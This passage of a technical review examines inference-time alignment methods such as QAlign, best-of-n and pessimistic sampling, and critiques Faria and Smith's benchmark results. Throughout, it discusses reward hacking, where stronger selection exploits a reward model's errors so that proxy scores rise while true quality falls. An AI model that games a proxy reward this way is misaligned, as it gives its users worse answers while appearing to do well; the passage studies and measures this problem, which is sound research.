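where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because more draws also find more of the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss really does grow in this way. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best achievable guarantee is proportional to ε√C. If ε is 0.001 and C is close to 1, that is 0.01 against 0.001.

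Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims at the distribution

p(y|x) · max{0, (r(y,x) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. This distribution is the best trade-off between reward and distance from the base model when the chi-squared divergence measures the distance. That divergence averages the squares of the relative changes in probability, so it penalizes a huge increase for a rare answer much more heavily than the KL divergence does. At β = 0.5, the one-in-a-million nonsense gets a probability of about 0.002% instead of 99.8%. In the three-answer example, C gets 22% instead of 52%, and B gets 58%. The two penalties use different scales, so equal values of β are not equally strong, and a small enough β makes C the most likely answer here too.

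Huang and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best achievable guarantee with the right β, and that for any fixed β the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. They also point out that QAlign's target, the tilted distribution, can miss the best achievable guarantee whatever the value of β. They base this on work by Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), who studied training and concluded in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization. These are worst-case results, so tilting may still work well on ordinary prompts.

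The experiments in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* are less decisive than the proofs. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, a weak reward model and 8,192 answers per GSM8K problem, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n roughly matched or slightly beat the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across the three tasks were not statistically significant, even though the researchers used the best β for each combination.

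Yu and colleagues change the reward instead of the target. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lower an answer's reward when the prediction is poor. A poor prediction suggests that the answer is unlike those the reward model can judge. They consider methods that favour typical answers too conservative, because such methods also penalize better answers that are slightly unusual. QAlign could use their adjusted reward as r without changing the sampler.

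The best remedy also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses win rate, the chance that an answer beats another in a pairwise comparison, instead of average quality. Sriraman and Block prove that a simple variant of best-of-n eliminates reward hacking while remaining statistically optimal, and that earlier approaches are suboptimal by this measure.

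Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n as n grows and tilted distributions as β shrinks. They prove that as selection gets stronger, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Tilting can therefore produce the same rise and fall as best-of-n. QAlign's fixed β is one point on that curve, and it may lie on either side of the peak.

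Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random n. If rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the base model differs by at most 0.007 from that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. The method needs no Markov chain, but it uses only the ranking of answers, so it approximates a tilt by percentile rank rather than by raw reward.

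In soft best-of-n, the user draws n answers and picks one at random with weights exp(r/β). In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, this avoided the fall in quality when β was well chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method on models that control robots, with weaker results. With 75 candidate actions, it helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

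Khalaf and colleagues find the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which requires a sample of answers with both reward scores and a trusted measure of quality. QAlign users could choose β similarly, by running the chain at several values and checking the final votes. Faria and Smith already had the data to do this for mathematics, since the GSM8K training problems they used to set the acceptance rate come with correct answers.

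## What the experiments found

Faria and Smith tested QAlign in two sets of experiments, the first with a reward model built for grade-school mathematics and the second with a general-purpose one. In both, they sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, and the model wrote out its reasoning before the final answer.

### A reward model built for mathematics

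The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Faria and Smith started the reward model as a copy of the base model and trained it on 64 pairs of solutions per problem. They set β to 1. The competing methods were best-of-n, majority voting and weighted majority voting, each with 4,096 solutions per problem.

The experiments used two test sets, GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K's problems or adds irrelevant clauses. Some models lose up to 65% of their GSM8K accuracy on these variations. GSM-Symbolic therefore tests how well each method works on problems that differ from the reward model's training data.

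On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation increased. Majority voting improved at first and then levelled off. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Weighted majority voting did well up to about 9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per problem and then fell behind. With that much computation, an 8-billion-parameter model can generate roughly 60,000 tokens, or a few hundred solutions. QAlign's advantage on GSM8K therefore appears only with large amounts of computation, and a user who can generate only a few dozen solutions has little reason to prefer it.

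On GSM-Symbolic every method did worse, and the two that rely most directly on reward scores, best-of-n (BoN) and weighted majority voting (WMV), declined more than majority voting (MV). Faria and Smith report that QAlign matched majority voting "with enough compute", but not that it did better. Their list of contributions is less careful, giving a 98% gain on GSM-Symbolic and describing QAlign as "beating BoN, MV, and WMV".

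They also take the tie as a sign that QAlign can extract useful information from an unreliable reward model. This doesn't follow, because majority voting reached the same accuracy without a reward model. If the reward model gave every answer the same score, the length ratio would make QAlign sample from the base model in the long run, and its vote would also match majority voting. The tie does suggest that the bad scores hurt QAlign less than they hurt best-of-n and weighted voting.

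### What the percentage gains mean

QAlign's headline gains in accuracy over a single generation are 35% on GSM8K, 98% on GSM-Symbolic and, in the second set of experiments, 57% on average over five benchmarks. All three are relative gains rather than percentage points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, these gains imply that a single generation solved at most 74% of the GSM8K problems and at most about half of those in GSM-Symbolic.

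Much of each gain comes from taking many samples. Majority voting tied with QAlign on GSM-Symbolic, so it must also have gained about 98% there. In the second set of experiments, QAlign's average accuracy was 67.1%, which implies about 42.7% for a single generation. Majority voting reached 62.3%, a 46% relative improvement over a single generation.

A single generation at temperature 1.0 is also a weak baseline. Lowering the temperature alone gave Karan and Du's mathematics model most of the improvement that their sampler did, with no extra samples. Faria and Smith don't report a low-temperature baseline, so the 57% may include some improvement that a lower temperature alone would have given.

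### A general-purpose reward model

The second set of experiments is closer to how people would use QAlign. The base model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, and the reward model was the public one from the same project. Faria and Smith set β to 0.5 and added the project's DPO model as another baseline. Its developers had trained it from the same base model, using the same 271,000 preference pairs as the reward model. Faria and Smith applied majority voting to the DPO model as well, so that it could also use extra computation.

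The experiments used five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500 contain math problems, MMLU-Redux is a cleaned-up set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a false answer. IFEval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions. Its answers are open-ended, so voting is based on how much their wording overlaps. The table gives accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per prompt.

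| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted majority voting | QAlign | DPO model with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

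Of the four methods that use the SFT model, QAlign scores best on all five benchmarks. Its largest leads over majority voting are 8.6 points on MATH500 and 7.8 on TruthfulQA.

QAlign roughly ties with the DPO model. The DPO model leads by 0.1 points on GSM8K, 0.2 on MMLU-Redux and 0.8 on IFEval, while QAlign leads by 2.2 points on MATH500 and 6.1 on TruthfulQA. Without TruthfulQA, QAlign's average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3.

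The table has no error bars. On 500 problems, an accuracy of 58% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so QAlign's lead over the DPO model on MATH500, which is 11 problems or 2.2 points, could easily be chance. The lead on TruthfulQA is larger, but it's unclear what the score measures. The table labels it MC2, which normally means the share of probability that a model assigns to the true options, but the prompt asks for one letter out of four, and the methods vote on that letter. Faria and Smith don't explain how they got an MC2 score from a vote.

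The DPO model also starts from a lower error rate and levels off sooner, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants only a few samples. The experiment doesn't show whether sampling from the tilted distribution is better in principle than training towards it. DPO has its own setting for how far the model may move from its starting point, and Faria and Smith used the released model as it was, so the two methods may have had different targets. They also didn't run QAlign on top of the DPO model, which someone who already had that model might want to do.

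### Why best-of-n does so badly

At 1,024 samples, best-of-n was 13.6 points behind QAlign on average and nearly 18 points behind majority voting on MATH500. Its error rate began to rise at a smaller budget than in the first set of experiments. Faria and Smith conclude that best-of-n is "not an effective test-time approach" for real alignment problems.

If a single generation averages about 42.7%, best-of-n is still 11 points better than taking one answer. The table also shows best-of-n at a budget past its peak, and a sensible user would have stopped earlier. The size of the decline after that peak may not carry over to other models. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model and found almost no decline on competition problems.

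The comparison between best-of-n and QAlign also changes both the sampler and the rule for choosing the final answer. Majority voting draws independent samples, as best-of-n does, and chooses the answer by vote, as QAlign does. Its average is 8.8 points above best-of-n's and 4.8 points below QAlign's. Majority voting therefore achieves nearly two thirds of QAlign's gain over best-of-n without using a reward model.

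The experiments don't report the accuracy of the top-scoring answer from QAlign's chain. If that accuracy fell as the chain ran longer, it would mean that the vote protects QAlign from over-optimization. If it held up, the explanation that QAlign avoids over-optimization by sampling from a fixed target distribution would be more plausible. Faria and Smith could have checked this without new samples, since the sampler had already scored every answer in the chain.

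### Weighted voting as the closer comparison

Comparing QAlign with weighted majority voting best isolates the effect of the sampler, because with the same β both methods approach the same vote. QAlign leads by 7.9 points on average across the five benchmarks, but most of that lead comes from IFEval, where it scores 75.4 and weighted voting scores 49.5. On the other four benchmarks, QAlign's average lead is about 3.3 points.

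Weighted voting's IFEval score is strange because it is ten points below that of best-of-n. If the weights are nearly equal, weighted voting does the same as the unweighted method, which scored 72.6. If one answer has nearly all the weight, weighted voting picks that answer, since nothing resembles it more than itself. This is the same as best-of-n, which scored 59.3. Weights between these extremes could in principle do worse than both, but such a large gap would be surprising. Faria and Smith give no explanation, and an error in the code is possible.

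This one number also affects how they rank the other methods. They write that majority voting outperforms weighted majority voting in these experiments. That is true of the five-benchmark average, but weighted voting is ahead by 2.4 to 3.6 points on MATH500, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Redux. The reward model's scores were evidently somewhat useful on those three benchmarks, even without a Markov chain.

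The 3.3-point gap needs explaining too, because two methods with the same limit should agree once both have enough samples. Their explanation would be that weighted voting is short of good answers. Uneven weights do waste votes. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then n weighted votes are worth about

n · exp(−σ²/β²)

equal ones. When β is close to σ, 1,024 weighted votes are worth roughly 400, but when β is half of σ they are worth only about 20. A vote of 20 is noisy, and this could well account for a few points.

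QAlign's Markov chain may not have converged to the tilted distribution. If it mixes slowly, its samples come from somewhere between the base model and the tilted distribution. With an imperfect reward model, this milder distribution can give better answers than the tilted one, and part of QAlign's success would then come from not having converged. The GSM8K results give some reason to take this seriously, because weighted voting did slightly worse there than majority voting, while QAlign did better than both.

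Comparing the average reward along the chain with the weighted average reward of the independent samples would help separate the two explanations. The two averages should be equal if both have converged. A clear difference would show that at least one had not, and running each for longer would show which was still changing. The published results don't include either check.

### Computation and waiting time

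The methods differ in how much compute they use per sample. QAlign generates about half as many tokens per sample as the other methods, but it also scores each answer with a reward model as large as the base model, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. If the base and reward models both reuse their stored computations, a QAlign sample takes about as much compute as a majority-voting sample and about half as much as a best-of-n or weighted-voting sample. The comparison with the DPO model therefore uses roughly equal compute, and QAlign outperforms weighted voting with less compute.

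The results don't include waiting time. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 1,024 samples with 300-token answers takes 26 minutes for one prompt, before any time for scoring. With enough hardware, 1,024 independent answers take three seconds at the same speed. The chain's delay rules out long chains for someone waiting at a chat window, but it matters less for someone processing thousands of prompts overnight, who can run one chain per prompt in parallel.

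Comparing methods by time instead of tokens can reverse their ranking. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using computation on MATH-500 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Making the model reason for longer needed fewer tokens than majority voting over parallel answers, but majority voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. The paper did not study Markov chains, but QAlign has the same weakness as longer reasoning, in a more severe form. The *ETS* experiments show how to report time, by giving each method's average time next to its accuracy and comparing methods within a time limit.

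Longer answers would add to the problem. In *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) consider a similar sampler for models that reason about images. It also rewrites the ends of answers, and they warn that on long chains of reasoning it often mixes slowly, rejects many proposals and takes a long time to generate them. Their own method rewrites only the two most recent reasoning steps.

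### What the experiments leave out

β is the most important gap. Both sets of experiments use a single value, so they can't show whether a smaller β would bring back over-optimization or whether a larger one would have worked better still. New chains for every value would be expensive, but a sweep for weighted majority voting would have been nearly free, because the same scored samples can be reweighted with any β. This would at least have shown how sensitive the target is.

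Faria and Smith also don't report the reward scores of the answers that each method returned. Gao and colleagues' evidence of over-optimization was that the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. The QAlign results include only accuracy, so readers can't tell how strongly each method was optimizing the reward when its accuracy changed.

Accuracy is a good standard for mathematics, where it is more reliable than any second reward model. It is a weaker measure of alignment in the ordinary sense of giving people answers they prefer. IFEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the five, checks whether an answer follows instructions, which is a small part of what makes an answer good. The experiments did not use human judges, or a gold reward model as a substitute, to compare QAlign's answers with those of other methods.

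All the language models had 8 billion parameters. A stronger base model makes fewer mistakes for a reward model to overrate, but it may also leave fewer for a vote to correct, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

### Publication and outside tests

After the April 2025 preprint, the paper appeared on the website of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, but the listing doesn't show whether it was in the main conference or a workshop. Faria and Smith's abstract there mentions only the Tülu 3 experiments. It leaves out the mathematics reward model and GSM-Symbolic, where the claim that QAlign beats majority voting was weakest. Faria's October 2025 blog post plots both sets of results again but adds no new ones.

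Independent tests and public reviews of QAlign are hard to find. The discussion on the paper's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, consists of an automated message recommending similar papers and a summary in which Faria repeats the 57% figure. Other programmers have written their own version of the algorithm for the Python library llm-samplers (*Source code for llm_samplers.qalign*), with a default of ten steps per prompt. The results in the table used about a hundred times as many steps, so someone who ran the library with its default settings would not be testing the method that Faria and Smith evaluated.

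The Tülu 3 experiments would be fairly easy to repeat because the base model, the reward model and the DPO model are all public. For the mathematics experiments, the preprint said that the reward model and its training data would be released "upon publication". Anyone without them would have to train a new reward model, whose errors might differ from the original's.
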